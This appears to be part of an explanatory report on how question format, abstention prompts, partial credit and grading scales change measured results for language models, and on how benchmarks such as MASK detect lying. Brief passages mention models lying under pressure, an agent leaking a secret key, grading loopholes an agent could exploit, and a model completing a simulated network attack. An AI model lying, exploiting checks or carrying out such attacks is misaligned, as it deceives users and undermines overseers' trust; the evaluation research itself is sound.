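Pushing Gemma 4 toward low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it toward high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it already rarely abstained. Pushing along a direction specific to token probability also changed the decision to answer. So the part of stated confidence that differs from token probability can influence the decision, but it isn't the only influence. The test covers only one model because the two directions were too similar in Gemma 3 to separate. The test also doesn't show whether pushing changed the model's readiness to commit or its belief that it was correct, since changing either should change the decision.

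### The same ratings, half the abstentions

Kumaran's standard prompt for deciding whether to answer included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. With a neutral version that left out this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

| GPT-4o on SimpleQA | With the warning | Without the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained overall | 72.2% | 34.6% |
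| Abstained when its answer was right | 65.1% | 28.3% |
| Abstained when its answer was wrong | 84.6% | 45.6% |
| Accuracy of the answers it gave | 80% | 70% |

The last row can be calculated from the others and GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 63.7%. The answers and confidence ratings were the same in both columns because the model gave them before it saw either prompt. The 0-to-100 confidence rating predicted the decision to answer about equally well with the warning (AUROC 0.84) and without it (0.82). Stated confidence can therefore help predict which answers a model will withhold, but it does not predict how many the model will withhold.

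A model can withhold its least confident answers first and still put the cutoff in the wrong place. This helps to reconcile Kumaran's results with RiskEval, in which GPT-5 mini's decisions about whether to answer usually did not match what its stated confidence and the penalty for a wrong answer required.

### Whether stated confidence is an honest report

An earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues supports the main finding. In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers. The earlier study described stated confidence as a distinct self-assessment, while Kumaran's later study describes it as a readiness to commit, and both interpretations fit the data. The two studies share a lead researcher and a method, so they don't independently confirm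 each other.

An experiment could separate the two descriptions by changing the stakes before the model rates its confidence. A warning that mistakes have serious consequences should make a model less likely to commit to an answer, but it shouldn't change the chance that an existing answer is right. If the ratings fell, they would be measuring something other than perceived correctness. The models in Kumaran's study rated their confidence before they saw any warning, so the study's change of prompt doesn't test this.

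Whether a confidence rating is honest depends on what the tester counts as the model's belief. GPT-4o's ratings look fairly honest if the belief is whatever guides the model's later behaviour, since they predicted its decisions with an AUROC of 0.84. But if the belief is the token probability, the ratings omit some of the information in it, because token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.61 for the ratings. This isn't evidence of deception, since the process that produces the ratings may not have full access to that information.

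## Measured capability in yes-no, multiple-choice and open questions

Response format also affects accuracy, because a model can guess more easily from a short list than with no list at all. Suppose a model knows the answers to 58 of 100 questions and guesses at random on the other 42:

| Response format | Known answers | Lucky guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 58 | 42 / 2 = 21 | 79% |
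| Four options | 58 | 42 / 4 = 10.5 | 68.5% |
| Open answer | 58 | Almost none | 58% |

### Correcting for guessing

Random guessing among K options earns an average score of 1/K, known as the guessing floor. The usual correction rescales accuracy, a, so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

For the yes/no test this gives (0.79 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.58, and for the four-option test (0.685 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.58. *MuseBench* (2026) uses the formula to combine questions with different numbers of options. *FactoryBench* (2026) points out that a score of 0.5 is no better than chance if the floor is 0.5, but is better than chance if the floor is 0.25. If every question has the same number of options, the correction can't change the ranking of the models, because it converts every score in the same way.

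Deducting 1/(K − 1) points for each wrong answer gives the same result when a model answers everything. It sets the confidence threshold at 1/K, which, as explained earlier, is too low to give a model a reason to abstain. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this penalty to 31 models that were allowed to abstain, and their ranking stayed close to the ranking by accuracy.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Suppose the model in the example can rule out two wrong options on each of the 42 four-option questions it doesn't know. It then guesses 21 of them correctly and scores 79%, which the correction lowers to 72%, although the model knows only 58 answers. If it instead picks a tempting wrong option on all 42, it scores 58%, which the correction lowers to 44%.

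Response bias causes a similar problem on yes/no tests. If the model says "no" whenever it doesn't know, it still scores 79% as long as half the right answers are "no". Its score rises to 91.6% if 80% of the right answers are "no", and falls to 66.4% if only 20% are. The correction converts these two scores to 83% and 33%.

The options can also give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would get 25%, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get 10%. Under the correction for guessing, its MMLU-Pro score would count as knowing 34% of the answers. Without this training, the same model scored 23%, and a model that can see the question may not use such clues. Still, the results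 show that 1/K can be far below what a model could score without understanding the question.

### Answer pooling

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* describes a way to make elimination harder without writing new questions. The procedure, called answer pooling, works like this:

1. Take several multiple-choice questions about the same passage, image, video or topic.
2. Combine all their options into one shuffled list.
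3. Ask the model to match each question to an option, using each option at most once.

For QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, combining the options from five four-option questions gives a list of 20. The chance of guessing all five answers falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about 1 in 1.9 million. A model that recognizes the right answers should lose no accuracy, unless another option in the list also answers the question. The study therefore attributes any loss of accuracy to elimination and calls this loss the "elimination credit".

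Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark. These are some of the QuALITY results:

| Model | Accuracy, multiple choice | Accuracy, pooled | All five right, multiple choice | All five right, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 78.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 87.3% | 64.3% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 28.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 21.7% | 7.3% |
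| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 3.7% |

Weaker models' scores generally fell more, and some models changed rank. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b fell below Gemma 3 12B. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, InternVL3-8B fell from fourth to last of nine. The rank correlation between the two formats, which would be 1 if the order were identical, was 0.87 to 0.97 on text benchmarks and 0.65 to 0.82 on image and video benchmarks.

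Pooling makes a saturated benchmark harder, but less so for the strongest model. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only three percentage points on QuALITY and one on MMLU-Pro. Its rate of getting all five answers right leaves more room for improvement, but most of that room comes from the stricter marking, which lowered its score from 95.5% to 78.7% before any pooling. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so they would probably score higher at their usual settings.

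Elimination probably doesn't explain the whole loss either. On QuALITY, at least 82% of each model's choices came from the question's original four options, so at most 18% were options that pooling had added. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 24 points, so it must sometimes have switched from the right answer to one of the original wrong options. Handling 20 options at once may have made the task harder.

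To check for this, the study replaced all the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions. Every text model then did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice. But unrelated answers are easy to rule out, which could hide any drop in performance caused by the longer list.

#### Removing the right answers

The study also removed two of the five right answers from each QuALITY list and told the models to write "none" where the answer was missing. The false-answer rate is the share of these unanswerable questions that a model answered anyway. For comparison, the models got the same questions one at a time, with either a similar instruction or "None of these answers is correct" as an option.

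| Model | False answers, pooled | False answers, single question with instruction | False answers, single question with printed option | Wrongful abstention, pooled | Wrongful abstention, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
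| gpt-oss-120b | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Across all 11 text models, the false-answer rate in the pooled format ranged from 0.17 to 1.00. Accuracy on the questions that still had an answer predicted this rate poorly. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got 75% of those questions right, but their false-answer rates were 0.28 and 0.70.

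With the printed option, false-answer rates ranged from only 0.10 to 0.56, though wrongful abstention rose for all but one model. The questions with a printed option were also asked one at a time rather than pooled, so this comparison combines the effects of two changes. The middle column helps separate them. Most of Flash-Lite's improvement came from answering one question at a time, while nearly all of Qwen3-8B's came from the printed option.

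### Plausible alternatives and confidence

Listing the options can change calibration as well as accuracy. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, had nine models answer factual questions in their own words, then choose from the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The models gave their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. The questions came from SimpleQA, which is hard, FaVIQ, which is moderately difficult, and TriviaQA, which is easy. Each cell gives the result without options and then with them:

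| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | FaVIQ accuracy | FaVIQ ECE | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.45 → 0.04 | 56% → 81% | 0.32 → 0.04 | 90% → 96% | 0.07 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% → 65% | 0.61 → 0.17 | 55% → 80% | 0.36 → 0.06 | 90% → 95% | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% → 47% | 0.75 → 0.32 | 47% → 70% | 0.43 → 0.16 | 81% → 88% | 0.10 → 0.07 |
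| Llama 3 70B | 13% → 56% | 0.76 → 0.24 | 45% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.14 | 83% → 91% | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% → 46% | 0.80 → 0.37 | 36% → 59% | 0.58 → 0.30 | 70% → 82% | 0.23 → 0.11 |

All nine models were more accurate on all three sets when given answer options. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gain. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 8% to 47%, but guessing at random on every question it couldn't answer would have raised it only to about 31%. It must also have recognized some answers it couldn't produce, or ruled out some of the wrong ones. The options sometimes misled models, too. GPT-4o answered 137 SimpleQA questions correctly only without options, compared with 1,569 only with them.

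Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in every case except GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA. Chhikara took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they have to consider the opposite of what they believe. Showing a model four plausible names might similarly lower its confidence in its first choice.

However, the models' confidence appears to have barely changed. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA, this gives an average confidence of about 83% without options and 79% with them, while its accuracy rose by 39 percentage points. Its calibration improved mainly because its accuracy rose toward its confidence.

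Chhikara suggests that ECE rose on TriviaQA because the options inflated the two models' confidence, but this can't fully explain GPT-4o's ECE of 0.083 with options. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of those questions correctly, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.044. The rest must come from underconfidence.

### Whether the ranking survives

The models Chhikara tested date from 2025 or earlier. In newer comparisons, answer options also usually raise accuracy, but results differ on whether they change how the models rank. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered questions about one day's news, with five options and in free text. They ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever grader marked the free text.

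Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 atmospheric science problems with four options, then had them compute the answers by writing and running a program. Their paper, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, reports a reversal between the two formats.

| Model | Four options | Corrected for guessing | Computed answer within 5% |
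|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% |

Some models computed a wrong value and then picked the nearest option. Ran and colleagues also found faulty answer keys in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Without those templates, and with a more lenient 20% tolerance, the gap between the corrected score and the computed one was still 12 to 27 points. Writing a program is an extra demand, but on another set of problems it changed scores by only about three points for models that can code.

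Removing the options can also make a question unclear. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because those had no single clear answer without the options. Model rankings changed even on the remaining questions, with several of OpenAI's smaller models moving up and some open models moving down.

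#### How the marking of open answers affects the comparison

Someone has to decide whether an open answer is close enough to the right one, and this choice can change the ranking too. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested four systems on six sets of questions about videos. Two language models rated the open answers from 0 to 100, and ratings of at least 80 counted as right. The gap was largest on EgoSchema:

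| System | Multiple choice | Open, Claude as judge | Open, GPT as judge | Options shown only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia | 81.0% | 18.2% | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | Not tested |
| Deep Video Discovery | 73.8% | 25.4% | 25.6% | 75.0% |
| Active Video Perception | 71.8% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 69.6% |

Deep Video Discovery ranked third in multiple choice. In open answers, it ranked first with one judge and second with the other. In the last column, the systems searched the video without the options and saw them only when they had to give a final answer. They did about as well as when they had the options from the start, so the options didn't help much with finding evidence on this test. The options may have helped the systems eliminate wrong answers, or shown them how specific an answer to give.

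Piercy and colleagues summarize a similar result for text questions from *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025), which tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Showing models the options before they reasoned inflated their scores relative to free text, but showing the options afterwards did not. Delaying the options keeps multiple choice simple to mark, although the model can still eliminate options at the last step.

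#### Different questions right in each format

Two formats can produce similar totals but different results on individual questions. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six clinical cases in both free text and multiple choice. The verdicts differed in 16 of the 42 pairs, with ten passes only in free text and six only in multiple choice. Six of the ten came from a single case about the cervical spine, so this small test doesn't show that free text is generally easier. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared answers to the same questions about audio recordings and found that 19% were right only in multiple choice and 6% only in open form. In one example, five models named the right answer unaided, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option from a list.

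#### True/false questions

True/false questions don't always produce the highest scores, even though they are the easiest to guess. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested models on the same mathematics problems in true/false, five-option multiple-choice and short-answer form. Models did better on short-answer than multiple-choice questions in eight of 15 comparisons and worse in two. True/false and short-answer scores differed significantly in six of ten comparisons, and in four of those six the models did better on true/false questions whose right answer was "false".

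Newer models show a similar pattern, scoring lower on true/false than on multiple-choice questions. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models averaged 87.5% on true/false and 94.45% on multiple choice. In *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest multiple-choice score of 12 models on art history, at 96.5%, but scored only 58.7% on true/false. Both studies used different questions for each format, so the true/false questions may have been harder.

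## Pass-or-fail marking, partial credit and rating scales

The same answers can get different scores depending on how a tester marks them. The marking method matters most for tasks with several steps, because a model can get most steps right without finishing the task. All-or-nothing marking gives a point only if every step is right, while partial credit gives a share of the point for each correct step.

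Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model has the same chance p of getting each one right, whatever happens on the others. Its average partial score is p, and its chance of completing the whole task is p¹⁰:

| Success per step | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If each new model is a little better at the individual steps, partial scores rise steadily, but the rate of full success barely moves at first and then climbs quickly. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 adds half a percentage point to the full-success rate, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 points. A small test makes the climb look even more sudden. On 100 of these tasks, a model that gets half the steps right has a 91% chance of completing none, so under all-or-nothing marking it would probably look the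 same as a model that can't do any of the steps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to the paper, nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

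Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the marking. They started from the observation that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, tends to fall smoothly as its number of parameters N grows. For illustration, they set the loss at (N/c)^α, where c and α are constants and α is negative. Then:

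p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

chance that an answer of L tokens is entirely right ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that a single token is right. The second line repeats the ten-step example with tokens in place of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't really independent, but the formula still produced curves much like the published ones.

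Schaeffer and colleagues then tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of exactly right answers jumped as the models got larger. When they marked the same outputs again by counting the token additions, deletions and changes needed to reach the right answer, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance at getting the whole answer right.

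This is strong evidence about those two tasks, because only the marking changed. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. One gives a point if the right option has the highest probability, and the other if the output matches the right answer exactly. That percentage is harder to interpret, since it depends partly on how often the tests used those measures. But when the researchers switched from the multiple-choice measure to the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps they examined disappeared. They also made image networks whose errors shrank smoothly seem to gain an ability suddenly, by counting only the images with an error below a cutoff.

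Their conclusion covered only some of the abilities previously claimed to be emergent, and they said that language models might still have emergent abilities. Later work has looked for jumps that smoother measures don't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at successive stages of training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all started to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error.

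Other replies concern how models work or how researchers identify a jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers, so the ability really is missing from smaller models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench. For a rising series of results, the score is:

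emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring models)

For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85 / 10 = 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last model is far better than the other three.

A sudden rise in a pass rate is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but some sudden changes seem to be real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists across other measures, data subsets and prompts, and whether a change inside the model explains it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute over sudden jumps is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task. Someone who needs a sum has little use for an answer with four of its five digits right, so a jump in exactly right answers matters to that person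 even if the model improved gradually.

### Finished tasks and partial scores

Tests of AI agents now often report both kinds of score. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has agents operate a computer to complete 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. At the end, the evaluation program compares the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, on average 27 per task, and gives each task a score sᵢ from 0 to 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, writes the two overall results for N tasks in this way:

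full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

partial score = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

These are the results for three agents that could take several actions at once. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
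| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Someone who wants to hand over a whole job without reviewing the result needs the full-completion rate, which is about one in five for Opus 4.8. The partial score is more useful to someone who plans to finish the work by hand, because it shows how much of the checked work is in place when the agent stops. Opus 4.8 fully completed 58% more tasks than GPT-5.5, but its partial score was only 11% higher.

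Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rank in a different order depending on the measure. This is only weak evidence that they have different strengths, because they differ by 0.6 points in partial score and by five or six tasks in full completion. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% full completion and a partial score of 53.3% for Qwen-CUA-Max. If the two teams ran the benchmark the same way, Qwen-CUA-Max is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on one measure and slightly behind on the other. A developer could publish only the more flattering figure. *RSIAgent* used only the 82 tasks that run offline, so its results aren't comparable with these.

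The results also show that the ten-step example is too simple. An agent with an independent 55% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete about one task in ten million. Opus 4.8 completed one in five, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks. A partial score of 55% therefore doesn't mean the agent usually gets about halfway. Longer tasks were still harder to complete. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and neither completed any that take longer than 163 minutes.

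### When each step depends on the one before

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of full completions for a simulated attack on a corporate network. The simulation, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

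The number of complete runs shows how often a model can take over a network like this one without help, while the number of steps shows how close it gets when it fails. No model had completed the attack before Mythos Preview, so a tester who counted only complete runs would have recorded zero for every earlier model and missed their progress.

The average hides some of the variation between runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps therefore comes from the runs it finished.

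Counting steps can understate what a model can do. If each step of an attack depends on the one before, a model that gets stuck at step 12 gets no credit for the later steps, even if it could have done them all. The institute saw something similar in a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, so the result is weak evidence about how well it could attack the industrial equipment.

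In May 2026, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten and averaged around 22 steps, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview, according to an institute chart that The Decoder reproduced. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six successes could be chance.

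### How the grading scale affects agreement

A program can check whether an agent has reached a server or sent a file, but a person or another model usually has to judge the quality of a summary or a piece of advice, and that grader needs a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used them to grade 150 items from six benchmarks, on subjects such as toxic language, moral choices and the quality of summaries. Every student graded every item on all three scales, in random order.

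Li and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). Ordinary correlation ignores a constant difference between graders, but this version of the ICC counts it as disagreement. For n items and k graders, it is:

ICC = (M_I − M_E) / (M_I + (k − 1) × M_E + (k/n) × (M_R − M_E))

M_I measures how much the scores vary between items, M_R how much they vary between graders, and M_E the variation that remains. Suppose a person gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and a model gives them 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, but the ICC is 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, because M_I is 2, M_R is 1.5 and M_E is 0.

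The table shows agreement within each group, and then between the students' average scores and the models' average scores:

| Measure | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC among students | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| ICC among models | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| ICC between students and models | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Average gap between students and models, as a share of the scale | 11.1% | 12.2% | 11.5% |

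Agreement between students and models was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. Agreement among the models was slightly higher on the 0–10 scale than on the others, so it is a poor guide to whether models grade as people do.

The 0–5 scale's advantage of 0.013 over 0–100 is too small to matter much. When Li and colleagues changed only Gemini's temperature, its agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale varied far more, between 0.704 and 0.784. The 0–5 scale was best on four of the six benchmarks, while 0–100 did better at rating sentence similarity and 0–10 did better at rating open-ended conversation. The 0–10 scale was more consistently weak, with the lowest agreement for five of the six models, though agreement varied more between models than between scales.

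Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a grader could give 3.7 out of 5, which is as fine a distinction as 74 out of 100. Their experiment therefore tested the range of numbers, and it doesn't show that six grades are better than eleven or 101. Changing the range was enough to change the grades. For open-ended conversation, one model's scores on the three scales had an average ICC of only 0.740 with each other, even after Li and colleagues converted them to the same range.

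The pooled figures also hide large differences between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC among models was 0.969 for sentence similarity but 0.573 for summaries, while the ICC among students was 0.930 for summaries. A high overall figure can therefore come from the easy-to-grade tasks, even if the models disagree on the tasks where a tester most needs a grader.

### Replacing one rating with many yes/no checks

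Another way to get graders to agree is to ask narrower questions. Graders of health answers often use Likert scales, which have ordered options such as 1 to 5. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*), Google researchers broke each of these broad ratings into many specific yes/no questions to grade answers about diabetes, obesity and heart disease. Graders agreed significantly more on the yes/no questions, as measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

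The full list of questions was too long for people to use, so the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove those that were irrelevant to a particular answer. Its decisions matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time, and agreement between graders was about as high as when people selected the questions. Grading with the shorter lists took both experts and non-experts about half as long as grading with Likert ratings.

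The yes/no questions were also better at detecting poor answers. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, the researchers had a model answer health questions twice, once with the person's full data and once with key test results removed and an instruction not to use personal data. An automated grader using the yes/no questions consistently scored the full-data answers higher. When it used Likert ratings, the difference was smaller and inconsistent.

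This is a good practical case for binary marking, but it doesn't show that a yes/no answer is better than a graded answer to the same question. The researchers changed the number of questions, how specific they were, and the permitted answers all at once. Narrow questions leave less to interpret, and averaging over many of them cancels some of the graders' mistakes. Asking the same narrow questions with a five-point scale might have worked just as well. If many of the questions were about whether an answer used the person's data, they would also be bound to detect that the data was missing. Metwally and McDuff themselves say that the nuance of a Likert rating can be useful.

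### What a checklist total conceals

Yes/no checks can add up to a graded score because different checks can set different standards. If they range from easy to hard, a weak answer passes only the easy ones and a strong answer passes nearly all, much as a rating scale has several thresholds. Ten equally weighted checks give eleven possible scores, but if all ten always pass or fail together, they give only two, the same as a single check.

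The total score depends on how much weight each check carries. Suppose a grader scores two health answers on ten equally weighted checks. One answer fails only the check for clear formatting and the other fails only the check for a dangerous dose, so both score 90%. If the dose check carries half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the scores become 94% and 50%. Overlapping checks also add weight, since three questions about one fact make that fact count three times.

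A total also omits anything that nobody thought to check. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grading program checks only the places along the way, a driving route gets credit too. The benchmark's designers looked for such loopholes by inspecting agents' attempts and having coding agents write adversarial tests. A separate safety report covers some harmful side effects, such as an agent successfully publishing a software project but leaking a secret access key that was in one of the files.

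Strict marking is especially sensitive to mistakes in the checks. Suppose each of 27 checks has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing correct work. A perfect attempt would then get an average partial score of 99%, but would have only a 76% chance of passing every check. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore also looked for correct solutions that its checks would reject, for example because of harmless formatting differences. Most of the checks are programs. Model graders account for 11.5% of the total score, and they answer yes/no checklists instead of giving open-ended grades.

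### Whether graders know when they are wrong

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested whether a model's confidence could identify its grading mistakes, so that people would need to check only the doubtful grades. Seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, judged whether student answers in chemistry, general science and electronics met a requirement, yes or no. They were right about 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the subject and the size of the models.

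The researchers compared three sources of confidence: a stated rating from 1 to 10, the token probability of the verdict, and the share of five repeated verdicts that agreed. Stated confidence was the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.235 for token probability and 0.229 for repetition. Repetition was poorly calibrated because all five verdicts agreed 89.5% of the time, which counts as complete confidence. The other two methods also gave confidence above 0.8 in 86% of cases.

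Stated confidence was better calibrated but still poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Its AUROC averaged between 0.57 and 0.64 across subjects and model sizes, where 0.5 is chance. Among the larger models, token probability had a slightly higher AUROC in two of the three subjects, despite its worse ECE.

Using a model's stated confidence to identify reliable grades would probably save little work, judging by figures from Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, who nonetheless describe the method as practical. They calculated what share of its grading a school could automate if it accepted only the most confident verdicts and wanted at least 90% of them to be right. For the larger models, the average share was 31% in general science, 17% in electronics and 4% in chemistry. For the smaller models, it was below 10% in every subject.

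## Measured honesty and safety

A model that is 50% confident in a statement can't convey that with a yes or a no. If it has to choose, it will often be wrong, and a tester looking for dishonesty may mistake the error for a lie.

Asking twice doesn't solve the problem. A test of honesty might compare a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it has a reason to deceive. Suppose the model ignores the pressure and says "yes" with probability q each time. The chance that its two answers contradict each other is:

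2 × q × (1 − q)

If a model gives one answer to a yes/no question with probability q and the opposite answer otherwise, two independent answers will contradict each other with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 18% when q is 0.9 and 50% when q is 0.5. If a test counts a contradiction between the answers given with and without pressure as a lie, an undecided model (q = 0.5) will appear to lie half the time, even though the pressure has no effect on it. A bias toward "yes" or "no" can add more contradictions if one question reverses the other, because the model may give the same answer to both.

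### How MASK identifies a lie

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, is a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as stating something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

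1. A prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example because the truth would spoil a press statement.
2. The tester separately asks the model about the same fact three times, without any pressure. For yes/no facts, two related questions check whether the belief fits the model's other answers.
3. A second language model records what each reply asserts about the fact, if anything. A phrase such as "some people say" doesn't count as an assertion.
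4. A program compares the pressured statement with the belief.

If the belief answers are inconsistent or amount to "I don't know", the tester records "no belief" and the example can't count as a lie. This makes an undecided model less likely to be counted as lying. If it answered all five belief questions by flipping a coin, the answers would agree only one time in 16. The pressured reply would contradict them in half of those cases, so the model would appear to lie about 3% of the time, compared with 50% if there were only one belief question.

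The protection is weaker if a model's answers hardly vary. A model that is 51% confident and always picks the likelier answer will give the same answer all three times, so only the two related questions could reveal its uncertainty. Asking for a confidence figure might help, although stated confidence may partly reflect how ready the model is to commit to an answer.

Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and the automated results matched their labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labeled as honest or as lies. This second check is less independent, because a model rereading its own false statement may notice that it is false, as the grader did.

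### Evasion and missing beliefs

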